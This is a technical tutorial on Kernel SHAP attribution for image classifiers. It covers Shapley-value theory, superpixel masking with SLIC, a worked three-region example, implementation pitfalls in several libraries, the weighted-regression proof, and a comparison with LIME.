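# Kernel SHAP for images: crediting superpixels with a classifier's prediction

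## What does it mean to credit a region of an image with a prediction?

Kernel SHAP explains a single prediction of an image classifier. It divides the image into regions, runs the classifier on many copies of the image with different regions hidden, and estimates how much each region contributed to the prediction. Displayed over the image, these estimates form an attribution map. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for models of any kind, including image classifiers. It estimates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For an image, the players are the regions and the proceeds are the classifier's output.

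### The output to explain

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class it can recognise. In a neural network the last layer produces a class score, or logit, for every class. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, interpret such a score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. It can be any real number, including a negative one. The softmax function then converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

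$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The softmax denominator includes every class's score, so the probability of "pomeranian" can fall because the image contains either less evidence of a pomeranian or more evidence of something else. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, compared class scores with probabilities on a photograph whose three top classes were all subspecies of elephant. They hid small patches and mapped how much each one mattered. The three maps looked alike for the class scores, since much the same features identify every subspecies, but they differed for the probabilities, where the ears distinguished the winning subspecies from the other two.

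So an explanation has to specify which number it explains. This could be the score, the probability $p$, or the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) describes the log-odds as the typical choice for computing Shapley values for images.

Kernel SHAP needs only black-box access, which means submitting images and reading the outputs without seeing the network's weights or gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this makes it usable on models that have no gradients. It would also work on a classifier behind a web interface, provided the interface returns a number for the class and not just a label.

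### Regions, masks and the value function

Single pixels are usually too small to credit with a prediction. A 224 by 224 image, a common input size, has 50,176 of them, and hiding one rarely changes the output in a way anyone can interpret. Zintgraf and colleagues expected removing a single pixel to have no effect. They did measure an effect on AlexNet, an early image network, but could make little sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. Patches of about 10 by 10 pixels gave them sharp, readable maps, while much larger patches blurred the result.

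Kernel SHAP for images usually works with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that tend to share a colour. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels that cover it without overlapping. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists patches, object proposals and semantic masks alongside superpixels as possible units, and the mathematics is the same for all four.

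A typical classifier accepts only complete images, so a region can't be cut out. Muting a region means replacing its pixels with a fill, such as the region's mean colour or plain black, and the choice of fill affects the result. A mask records which regions are muted (0) and which are visible (1). With four regions, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) leaves the first and last visible. The visible regions form a coalition, game theory's term for a group of players acting together.

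These pieces define the value function. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ regions, $x_S$ for the image with only the regions in $S$ visible, and $f_c$ for the classifier's output for class $c$. Then

$$v(S) = f_c(x_S).$$

Each run of the classifier on a masked image gives one value of $v$. The untouched image gives the full output, $v(N)$, and the image with every region muted gives the base value, $v(\varnothing)$. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, stress that the class stays the same for every coalition. If the classifier's top answer switches from dog to ball when the dog is muted, $v$ is still the output for dog.

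### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest way to credit a region is to mute it, leave everything else visible, and record how far the output drops:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used an early form of one-region occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across test images and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball stayed visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most. Examining that feature alone would not have revealed the wheel's effect on the output.

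Occlusion is cheap, at one model evaluation per region plus one for the untouched image. Its weakness shows up when regions carry overlapping evidence. Suppose an image has three regions: A is a dog's face, B its body and C its collar. Suppose too that the classifier gives these probabilities for "dog":

| Visible regions | Mask (A, B, C) | Output $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
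| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.7 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 |
| A, B | (1, 1, 0) | 0.8 |
| A, C | (1, 0, 1) | 0.8 |
| B, C | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 |

Muting the face (A) lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5, a drop of 0.4. Muting either the body (B) or the collar (C) lowers it to 0.8, so occlusion scores both at 0.1. But the body alone raises the output by 0.4 over the base value, while the collar alone does not change it. The body scores low only because the face still supports the prediction when the body is muted.

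Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the problem with hiding one feature at a time using the expression "1 OR 1". If the first value is hidden, the answer is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant, and the same goes for the second. Neither value gets any credit, even though the answer plainly depends on them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, note more generally that removing features individually can give every feature in a correlated group a score near zero, even when the group as a whole is important. Photographs contain many such groups, because neighbouring parts of an object are often evidence for the same class.

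### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value deals with overlap by measuring each region's effect in every possible context. Begin with all regions muted and reveal them one by one, noting how much the output changes at each step. A region's change depends on what was already visible, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. Three regions have six orders:

| Order of revealing | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
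|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| C, A, B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| C, B, A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.50** | **0.25** | **0.05** |
| One-region occlusion | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The body now gets five times the credit of the collar. The three Shapley values sum to 0.8, which is the difference between the base value of 0.1 and the full output of 0.9. The occlusion scores sum to 0.6, so they account for only part of that difference.

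Many orders repeat the same comparison, and collecting the repeats gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change that region $i$ makes when it joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$: they can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, and the regions after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. For region A the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 each for joining B alone or C alone, and 1/3 for joining B and C together. That gives

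$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4) = 0.50.$$

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the formula, "at random" means drawing a size from 0 to $n-1$, each equally likely, and then drawing that many of the other regions.

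Štrumbelj and Kononenko derived the same numbers by another route, which makes it easier to see where the credit goes. They split the output into interactions, where the interaction of a group is whatever the group adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups. The face alone adds 0.6 and the body alone adds 0.4, but together they add 0.7 and not 1.0, so their interaction is −0.3. That negative number measures the overlap. The face and the collar together add 0.7, which is 0.1 more than they add separately, so their interaction is +0.1. The body and collar have none, and nothing is left over for the three together. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the regions in it:

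- A: 0.6 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50
- B: 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25
- C: 0.0 + 0.05 = 0.05

Occlusion, by contrast, subtracts the full overlap of 0.3 from the face's credit and again from the body's. It also gives the collar all of the 0.1 that the collar and face produce jointly. These two errors produce the tie between B and C. In the "1 OR 1" case, the chance of a 1 is 3/4 when both values are hidden, and knowing either value makes a 1 certain. The Shapley values split the gain of 1/4 equally, so each input gets 1/8, whereas occlusion gave it nothing.

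### The properties behind the formula

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable recipe among many. The argument for it rests on four properties:

- The values sum to the full output minus the base value, so the map accounts for the whole change and nothing else. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- A region that never changes the output, whatever else is visible, gets zero.
- Two regions are interchangeable if swapping one for the other never changes the output of any coalition that contains just one of them. Interchangeable regions get equal values.
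- Values add across models. If a combined classifier's output is the sum of two classifiers' outputs, each region's value for the combination is the sum of its values for the two.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four. The interactions help show why, in an argument close to the one Sarpong and Commey sketch. Apart from the base value, any value function is a sum of pieces, one for each group of regions, and each piece adds its interaction to the output only when the whole group is visible. Within one piece, regions outside the group never change the output, so they must get zero credit. The group's members are interchangeable, so they must get equal credit, and their credit must sum to the interaction. Each interaction must therefore be split equally among its group's members, and adding up a region's shares across all the pieces gives its Shapley value.

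Covert and colleagues observe that one-region occlusion passes three of the four tests but fails the first. Lundberg and Lee arrived at Shapley values from a different list of requirements. The main one, consistency, means that if a model changes so that a region's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, the region's value must not fall. They showed that among explanations that give each region a fixed amount and add up the amounts, only Shapley values combine consistency with a correct total.

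These theorems take the value function as given. They single out one way of dividing $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, but they don't determine whether to divide the class score or the probability, or whether black is a sensible fill. Two analysts who make different choices can get different Shapley values that are both correct.

### Reading a single value

A region's Shapley value can be negative, which means that revealing the region lowers the output on average. Zintgraf and colleagues found a similar effect in a photograph of a cockatoo, using their patch-removal method rather than Shapley values. The bird's face supported the predicted class, "cockatoo", but parts of its body counted against it. They thought this was most likely because the network used those parts as evidence for its second-ranked class, "white wolf".

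A value of zero is harder to interpret because it can mean either that the region never affects the output or that it raises the output in some contexts and lowers it equally in others.

The average can also hide a region's effect in the full image. Nagarajan and colleagues created an example by adding a red marker to every dog image, some cat images and no bird images, so that the marker became a cue for "dog". They call a feature a contextual distractor if adding it to an otherwise complete image lowers the score of the class being explained, even if the predicted label stays the same. Such a feature may still raise that score when little else is visible. In their experiments, the average contribution of distractors fell almost linearly as more of the image was shown. Shapley values often gave distractors more credit than did the least core, an alternative rule from game theory that divides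 the total so that no coalition's share falls far short of its own output.

Whether that is a fault depends on the question being asked. The Shapley formula gives the occlusion drop, the change in the prediction when only this region is muted, a weight of $1/n$ for $n$ regions. That is a third of the average with three regions but only a fiftieth with 50, and the rest comes from images with more of the picture muted. There is good reason to average this way when dividing the whole prediction among the regions, but someone who wants to know what would happen if only this region were missing should also look at the occlusion drop, which takes just one more run of the classifier.

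Computing the full average takes far more runs of the classifier. The three-region example took eight, one per coalition, and the number doubles with every region added, so 50 regions would take more than a thousand trillion. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the classifier on a sample of the masks and estimates all the Shapley values together by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs.

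## How does the method run on one image?

The SHAP software library grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper. One of its early notebooks uses Kernel SHAP to explain a prediction by VGG16 for a photograph of fruit. VGG16 is a 16-layer network from 2014 that sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes. The notebook is short and shows every step, but it needs a few fixes to work with current software. SHAP's *Image examples* no longer include it and mostly use Partition, another algorithm in the library.

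The procedure has seven steps:

1. Resize the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and divide it into regions with SLIC, a segmentation algorithm, set to 50 segments, compactness 30 and sigma 3.
2. Write a function that takes a mask of 50 zeros and ones, copies the photograph, and paints the fill over every region whose entry is 0.
3. Write a second function that preprocesses the masked images, runs VGG16 on them, and returns 1,000 class probabilities for each.
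4. Give the explainer this second function, a reference row of 50 zeros, and a row of 50 ones as the instance to explain.
5. Run the classifier on 1,000 masks and fit a weighted linear regression for each class. The 50 coefficients estimate the regions' Shapley values.
6. Run VGG16 on the untouched photograph and pick the three most probable classes.
7. For each of the three, paint every region with its value and lay the result over a faded copy of the photograph.

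Step 4 looks odd because the explainer is designed for rows of a table. According to the SHAP documentation, the library simulates a missing feature by substituting its value from a reference dataset. Here the features are the mask entries. The instance is all ones, so every region is visible. Replacing an entry with its reference value changes a 1 to a 0, which hides that region. The explainer works only with a function from 50 zeros and ones to 1,000 probabilities, not with the photograph.

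### How SLIC draws the regions

SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering, groups pixels that are close together in both colour and position. It places starting centres on a regular grid and assigns each pixel to the best-matching centre nearby. It then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats, up to ten times by default in scikit-image, the Python library that the notebook uses. The match between a pixel and a centre depends on a combined distance $D$:

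$$D^2 = \left(\frac{d_{\text{colour}}}{m}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_{\text{position}}}{s}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the grid spacing in pixels and $m$ is the compactness. For colour photographs, scikit-image measures colour distance in Lab space, where equal distances roughly match equal visible differences and black and white are 100 units apart.

The number of segments sets the grid spacing. With 50 segments in a 224 by 224 image, each segment covers about 1,000 pixels, so the centres start 32 pixels apart.

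Compactness sets how much position counts relative to colour. At 30, a colour difference of 30 units counts as much as a distance of one grid step. At the default of 10, a colour difference of only 10 units counts as much, so the boundaries follow colour edges more closely and the shapes are less regular. Higher values give squarer regions that are more likely to mix colours. The best value depends on the image's contrast, and the scikit-image documentation recommends trying powers of ten first.

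Sigma is the width, in pixels, of a blur applied before the clustering. A sigma of 3 smooths away fine texture, so the seeds on a strawberry don't shift the superpixel boundaries. The blur affects only the segmentation, and the classifier still receives the sharp photograph.

scikit-image may return more or fewer segments than requested. For a 224 by 224 image and a setting of 50, it starts from a 7 by 7 grid of 49 centres. After clustering, it merges fragments smaller than half the expected size into a neighbour, while larger detached pieces become separate regions.

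### The fill the notebook really uses

The notebook's masking function fills muted regions with the photograph's mean colour unless the caller specifies another fill. The notebook's call passes 255, the maximum for all three colour channels, so the muted regions turn white.

The notebook applies the fill colour before preprocessing the image. This order matters because VGG16's preprocessing subtracts ImageNet's average value from each colour channel. On a preprocessed image, a fill value of 255 would be brighter than white, and 0 would be an average, greyish colour rather than black.

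This stage can also use too much memory, because the explainer passes all its masks to the function in one call and the function builds all the masked images before running the network. A thousand masked images take about 1.2 gigabytes in the notebook's number format. Processing the masks in batches inside the function avoids this problem without changing the result.

### Matching the masks to the regions

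The masking function matches mask entries to regions by number, so entry 0 controls the region labelled 0, entry 1 the region labelled 1, and so on up to 49. This suits a segmentation whose labels start at 0, but SLIC's labels start at 1 in current versions of scikit-image.

With 49 regions, the notebook still assigns each value to the right region. Entry 0 masks nothing, so its value is zero, and entries 1 to 49 each control one region. The notebook uses the same numbering when it paints the values back onto the image.

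With 52 regions, the labels run from 1 to 52, and no mask entry controls the last three. Those regions stay visible even in the image meant to have every region muted, so the base value is wrong. The map also gives them a value of exactly zero, as if they had been tested and found to have no effect.

Masks that are too long do less harm. h1ros's *Explain the prediction for ImageNet using SHAP* reuses the notebook with 30 segments but keeps the 50-entry masks, so about 20 entries control no part of the image. These extra entries have a true Shapley value of zero and don't change the other regions' true values, but they waste model evaluations because many different masks produce the same image.

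Two lines prevent both kinds of mismatch:

```python
labels = slic(image, n_segments=50, compactness=30, sigma=3, start_label=0)
n = len(np.unique(labels))   # use n, not 50, for the rows of zeros and ones
```

DIANNA, an explanation library from the Netherlands eScience Center, uses nearly the same masking function but counts the regions before building its masks. However, its *Source code for kernelshap_image* has its own numbering fault. The masking loop matches entry $j$ to label $j$, but the painting loop gives label $j$ the value of entry $j-1$. With SLIC's default labels, region 2 receives the value measured for region 1, region 3 receives region 2's, and so on. Region 1 receives the value of entry 0, which masks nothing, and no entry masks the last region. Setting `start_label=0` fixes the masking but not the painting, which still shifts every value by one region.

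This diagnosis comes from reading the code, not from a published test. Such a fault would be easy to miss by eye because SLIC numbers its regions roughly row by row, so a shifted value usually lands on a neighbouring region. To check any library, a user can replace the classifier with a function that returns the average brightness of one chosen region. If the fill differs in brightness from that region, a correct map will show a nonzero value there and zero everywhere else.

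### Probability or score

The notebook loads VGG16 with a final softmax layer, so the region values explain probabilities. If the model is loaded in Keras with `classifier_activation=None`, it returns the class scores instead. Even the sign of a region's value can depend on which of these outputs is explained.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, apple and strawberry, and the image has a single region. Both classes score 0 when the region is muted. Revealing it raises the apple score to 1 and the strawberry score to 3. The region's value for the apple score is therefore +1. But its value for the apple probability is −0.38, because the strawberry score rises more and the probability of "apple" falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

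The log-odds offer a third choice. Written in terms of the class scores, they are

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k},$$

the score of the chosen class minus a combined score for all the others. Like the probability, they compare classes, but they don't flatten out near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds. For a very confident classifier, a map of probabilities can therefore give little weight to changes that are large in terms of the scores.

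The choice also changes how regions share the credit. For the dog image with a face, a body and a collar, converting all eight outputs to log-odds and averaging over the six orders again gives:

| Region | Value (probability) | Share of total | Value (log-odds) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.50 | 63% | 2.58 | 59% |
| Body | 0.25 | 31% | 1.46 | 33% |
| Collar | 0.05 | 6% | 0.36 | 8% |

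The ranking survives in this case, but the face loses some of its lead. Nothing guarantees that the ranking will survive in others.

In the SHAP library, the option `link="logit"` converts probabilities to log-odds. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the guide to another implementation, suggests the same setting for classifiers that output probabilities. SHAP version 0.47.0 or later is preferable because it includes a fix for errors in this option, listed in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). A probability that rounds to exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so computing log-odds from the class scores is safer where those are available.

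The class score is the natural output to explain if we want to know what in the image the network recognizes as an apple, but the probability or the log-odds fit better if we want to know why it predicted apple rather than something else.

### From values to a picture

Each run of VGG16 returns the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, so the same 1,000 masked images can be used to explain every class. Only the regression has to be repeated for each class, and it takes little compute compared with running the network. A user who wants to explain three classes can identify them first and have the function return only those three columns, which avoids 997 regressions.

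Until version 0.45.0, SHAP's explainer returned a list with one array per class, and the notebook selects a class by its position in that list. Current versions return a single array indexed by image, region and class, so the notebook's code uses the class number as an image index and usually fails. The values for class `c` are now in `values[0, :, c]`.

The second change is easier to overlook because it causes no error. Since version 0.47.0, the explainer keeps only ten features by default and sets the rest to zero, so at least 40 regions of a 50-region image appear to have no effect. Passing `l1_reg=0` turns this selection off.

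Values can be positive or negative, so the colour scale has to be symmetric around zero. The notebook sets the scale from $-M$ to $M$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value, with green for positive, red for negative and full transparency at zero. Plotting software often fits the scale to the range of the data instead. If the values ran from −0.02 to 0.30, the midpoint would then be 0.14, and a region with a value of +0.05 would appear red, as if it were negative.

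The notebook uses one scale for all three maps, which makes them comparable but can leave the third almost blank if its class had a low probability throughout. The colours are also easy to misread. SHAP's plots usually show pixels that raise the prediction in red and those that lower it in blue, as cgarbin describes in *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, but the notebook uses red for those that lower it.

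The map gives every pixel in a region that region's value, so a large region looks more important than a small one with the same value. The total change in the output is the sum of the values of the regions, not of the pixels.

### Settings in other libraries

Other packages run the same procedure with different defaults. *synapse.ml.explainers package* documents ImageSHAP, a version in SynapseML, Microsoft's distributed machine-learning library. Captum, the explanation library for the PyTorch framework, has a KernelShap class that works on any input, not just images.

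| | VGG16 notebook | DIANNA | SynapseML | Captum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | SLIC, 50 segments | SLIC, 100 segments | Superpixels, `cellSize` 16 | User supplies them |
| Colour against position | Compactness 30 | Compactness 10 | `modifier` 130 | None |
| Blur before segmentation | Sigma 3 | Sigma 0 | No setting | None |
| Fill | White | Mean colour of the image | No setting | 0 |
| Output explained | Probability | Whatever the model returns | Probability | Whatever the model returns |

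SynapseML sets the size of the superpixels rather than their number, so a larger photograph gets more of them. If 16 is the spacing in pixels, a 224 by 224 image has about 196 regions, four times as many as in the notebook. SynapseML's `modifier` also balances colour against position, but the library defines it separately, so 130 does not necessarily mean a very high compactness on scikit-image's scale.

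The user segments the image and passes Captum an array of region labels numbered from 0. Without this array, Captum treats every input number as a separate feature, which makes 150,528 features for a 224 by 224 colour image. Captum fills hidden regions with 0 by default, which is black only if the model takes raw pixel values. It explains one class per call, so explaining three classes takes three sets of model evaluations unless the user stores the outputs. Its default of 25 masks is too few to determine 50 separate coefficients.

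DIANNA's tutorials use different settings from its defaults. *4 kernelshap geometric shapes* uses 200 segments and 2,000 masks. *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Binary MNIST Model using KernelSHAP* uses 200 segments, 1,000 masks and a fill of 0 for handwritten digits.

Some packages don't use SLIC by default. Xplique's *Kernel Shap* uses quickshift, which also clusters by colour and position but has no setting for the number of regions. PnPXAI's *KernelShap* uses Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which merges neighbouring pixels step by step. Because defaults vary this much, "Kernel SHAP with default settings" is not enough information to reproduce a map. A report should also give the library version, the segmentation settings and resulting number of regions, the fill, the output explained and the number of masks.

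## Why does a weighted regression return Shapley values?

Kernel SHAP fits a linear regression to the classifier's outputs and takes the coefficients as Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly if the regression uses every mask and gives each one the right weight. This isn't obvious, because a Shapley value averages a region's effect over every order of revealing the regions, while a regression finds the closest linear fit, and image classifiers are far from linear.

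### The theorem and its kernel

The regression predicts the output for a mask by starting from a constant and adding a fixed amount for each visible region. If $z_i$ is the mask's entry for region $i$, the prediction is

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i.$$

The fit chooses the constant and the amounts that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \pi(|S|)\,\big[v(S) - g(z_S)\big]^2,$$

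where $z_S$ is the mask that leaves exactly the regions in $S$ visible. The theorem says that the amounts $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ are the Shapley values if the regression adds no penalty on the coefficients and a mask with $s$ of the $n$ regions visible has the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

These weights form the Shapley kernel. The binomial coefficient counts the masks that leave exactly $s$ regions visible. Only the relative weights matter, so *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses the simpler form $1/\binom{n-2}{s-1}$, which is $n$ times as large for every mask.

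The condition about penalties matters in practice because the SHAP library keeps only ten features by default, and the theorem doesn't cover this selection step. That is another reason to turn the selection off.

The result is older than Kernel SHAP. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, credit Charnes and co-authors, who in 1988 solved the regression for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size and obtained the Shapley value as a special case. Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they came across the earlier work while preparing their paper. Faigle and Grabisch also prove that every linear rule for dividing credit solves some least-squares problem. So the mere existence of a regression doesn't set Shapley values apart from other rules, and everything depends on the weights. (Anyone who looks up the weights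 in their paper should know that it prints the binomial coefficient $\binom{n-2}{s-1}$ where its reciprocal is needed.)

van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, found the original proof of the regression theorem incomplete and supplied a full one. He also found a mistake in Lundberg and Lee's other theorem, which derives Shapley values from consistency and a correct total. They had claimed that equal treatment of interchangeable regions follows from consistency, but it has to be a separate requirement. A simple rule shows why: reveal the regions in one fixed order and credit each with the change it makes. The credits have the correct total and satisfy consistency, but two interchangeable regions can get different amounts. The regression theorem survives this correction.

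### Two masks that the fit must match exactly

The kernel divides by $s$ and by $n-s$, so its weight is infinite when every region is muted and when every region is visible. Any error on those two masks would make the weighted sum infinite, so the fit has to match both outputs exactly. When every region is muted, the prediction is the constant, so $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$. When every region is visible, the prediction is the constant plus all the amounts, so the amounts must sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which is the efficiency property.

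Lundberg and Lee suggest using these two equations to eliminate two of the unknowns. Some implementations instead replace the infinite weights with a large number such as $10^6$, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes, which enforces the conditions only approximately. Written with exact conditions, the problem is

$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n} \sum_{0<|S|<n} \pi(|S|)\Big[v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Big]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

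### Why these weights work

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, solve this problem in closed form. Imagine drawing a partial mask at random, with probability proportional to its kernel weight. Let $A$ be the matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the chance that regions $i$ and $j$ are both visible. Let $b_i$ be the average of $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$ over these random masks, counting zero whenever region $i$ is muted. Then

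$$\phi = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}b - [v(N)-v(\varnothing)]}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The term with the fraction corrects the total.

The matrix is simpler than it looks. Its diagonal entries are all 1/2, and the kernel treats all regions alike, so the other entries are all equal too. They work out to $\frac12 - \frac{1}{2H}$, where $H = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}$. Putting these values into the solution reduces it to

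$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n} + 2H\,(b_i - \bar b),$$

with $\bar b$ the mean of the $b_i$. Every region starts with an equal share of the total, and the second term moves credit towards regions whose presence goes with high outputs. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits the solution in the same way.

It remains to check that this is the Shapley formula. Both are weighted sums of the classifier's outputs, so they agree if every output has the same multiplier in each. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) bases its proof on this idea. Take the output $v(S)$ for a mask with $s$ regions visible. In the regression solution its multiplier is

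- $\dfrac{1}{s\binom{n}{s}}$ for each region that is visible in the mask, and
- $-\dfrac{1}{(n-s)\binom{n}{s}}$ for each region that is muted.

For a visible region, the Shapley formula adds $v(S)$, the output just after that region joined, with weight $(s-1)!\,(n-s)!/n!$. For a muted region, it subtracts $v(S)$, the output just before that region joins, with weight $s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$. Writing out the binomial coefficients shows that these weights match the regression's. The outputs for the untouched and fully muted images have multipliers of $1/n$ and $-1/n$ in both formulas, which completes the proof.

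Comparing two regions gives a more intuitive reason for the kernel's shape. Subtracting one solution from the other leaves

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1} \operatorname*{average}_{|T|=s-1}\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})\big],$$

where $T$ runs over groups that contain neither region. In words: show some other regions together with $i$, swap $i$ for $j$, and record the difference in output. Average over all groups of one size, then over all sizes, with every size counting equally.

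A mask helps with this comparison only if it shows one of the two regions and mutes the other. With 50 regions, a random mask that shows a single region meets this condition for a given pair only 4% of the time, while one that shows 25 regions meets it 51% of the time. The kernel compensates by giving the single-region masks together about 13 times the total weight of the 25-region masks.

### The three regions again

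In the earlier example of a dog's face (A), body (B) and collar (C), all six partial masks have a kernel weight of 1/3, so the regression weights them equally. Fix the constant at the base value of 0.1 and leave the total free for the moment. Each region is visible in three of the six masks and shares one of them with each other region, so the best fit satisfies

- $3\phi_A + \phi_B + \phi_C = 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.0$
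- $\phi_A + 3\phi_B + \phi_C = 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.5$
- $\phi_A + \phi_B + 3\phi_C = 0.0 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1$

The right-hand side for each region is the sum of the output minus the base value over the masks that show that region. Without the constraint, the solution is 0.54, 0.29 and 0.09, which sums to 0.92. The correct total is 0.8, so the constraint subtracts 0.04 from each value. This leaves 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05, the same Shapley values found by averaging over the six orders.

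The linear fit itself is poor:

| Visible regions | Output | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| A, C | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B, C | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The linear model's predictions differ from the classifier's output by as much as 0.15, but its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The theorem doesn't assume that the classifier is linear, so a large fitting error doesn't mean the Shapley values are wrong when the regression uses every mask. If it uses only a sample of masks, the coefficients have sampling error.

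In this example, averaging each region's effect when it is revealed first and when it is revealed last gives the same three values, (0.6 + 0.4)/2, (0.4 + 0.1)/2 and (0 + 0.1)/2, without any correction. This shortcut works whenever regions interact only in pairs. It fails when the classifier needs three regions together, because the average gives each region half of that joint effect instead of a third.

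### What the kernel means for 50 regions

A single mask with one of 50 regions visible has a weight of 1/50. A single mask with 25 visible has about 32 trillion times less, but there are 126 trillion such masks and only 50 of the first kind. To see where the regression gets its information, we have to add up the weight for each size. The total for size $s$ is proportional to

$$\binom{n}{s}\pi(s) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{s\,(n-s)}.$$

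With 50 regions, masks with exactly one region visible or exactly one muted get about 23% of the weight. Masks with at most five visible get about 27%, as do masks with at most five muted. Masks with exactly 25 visible get 0.9%.

More than a quarter of the weight therefore goes to images in which the fill covers at least 45 of the 50 regions. If a classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, its training set probably contained no images like these, but its outputs for them still help determine every region's value.

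An implementation can apply these weights by drawing masks in proportion to the kernel and counting them equally in the regression, as in Covert and Lee's formulation. Alternatively, it can draw masks from another distribution and weight each one by its kernel value divided by its probability of being drawn, the general rule that Fumagalli and colleagues give. If it draws masks in proportion to the kernel and also weights them by the kernel, it applies the kernel twice, and the coefficients no longer estimate Shapley values.

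### How LIME differs

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is an earlier method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It also mutes superpixels and fits a linear model to the outputs. Its goal is an approximation that holds near the original image, not a division of the output among the regions. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe its default procedure for images:

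1. Divide the image with quickshift.
2. Make 1,000 masks by flipping a fair coin for every region, and fill each muted region with its own mean colour.
3. Run the classifier on the masked images.
4. Weight each mask by its similarity to the untouched image.
5. Fit a ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, and highlight the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

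The weight in step 4 depends on the cosine distance between the mask and a row of ones. For a mask with $s$ of $n$ regions visible, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{s/n}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

with a width $\nu$ of 0.25 by default. The weight is 1 for the untouched image, about 0.5 when half the regions are muted, and 0.02 when only five of 50 are visible. The Shapley kernel, by contrast, treats nearly empty and nearly complete images alike.

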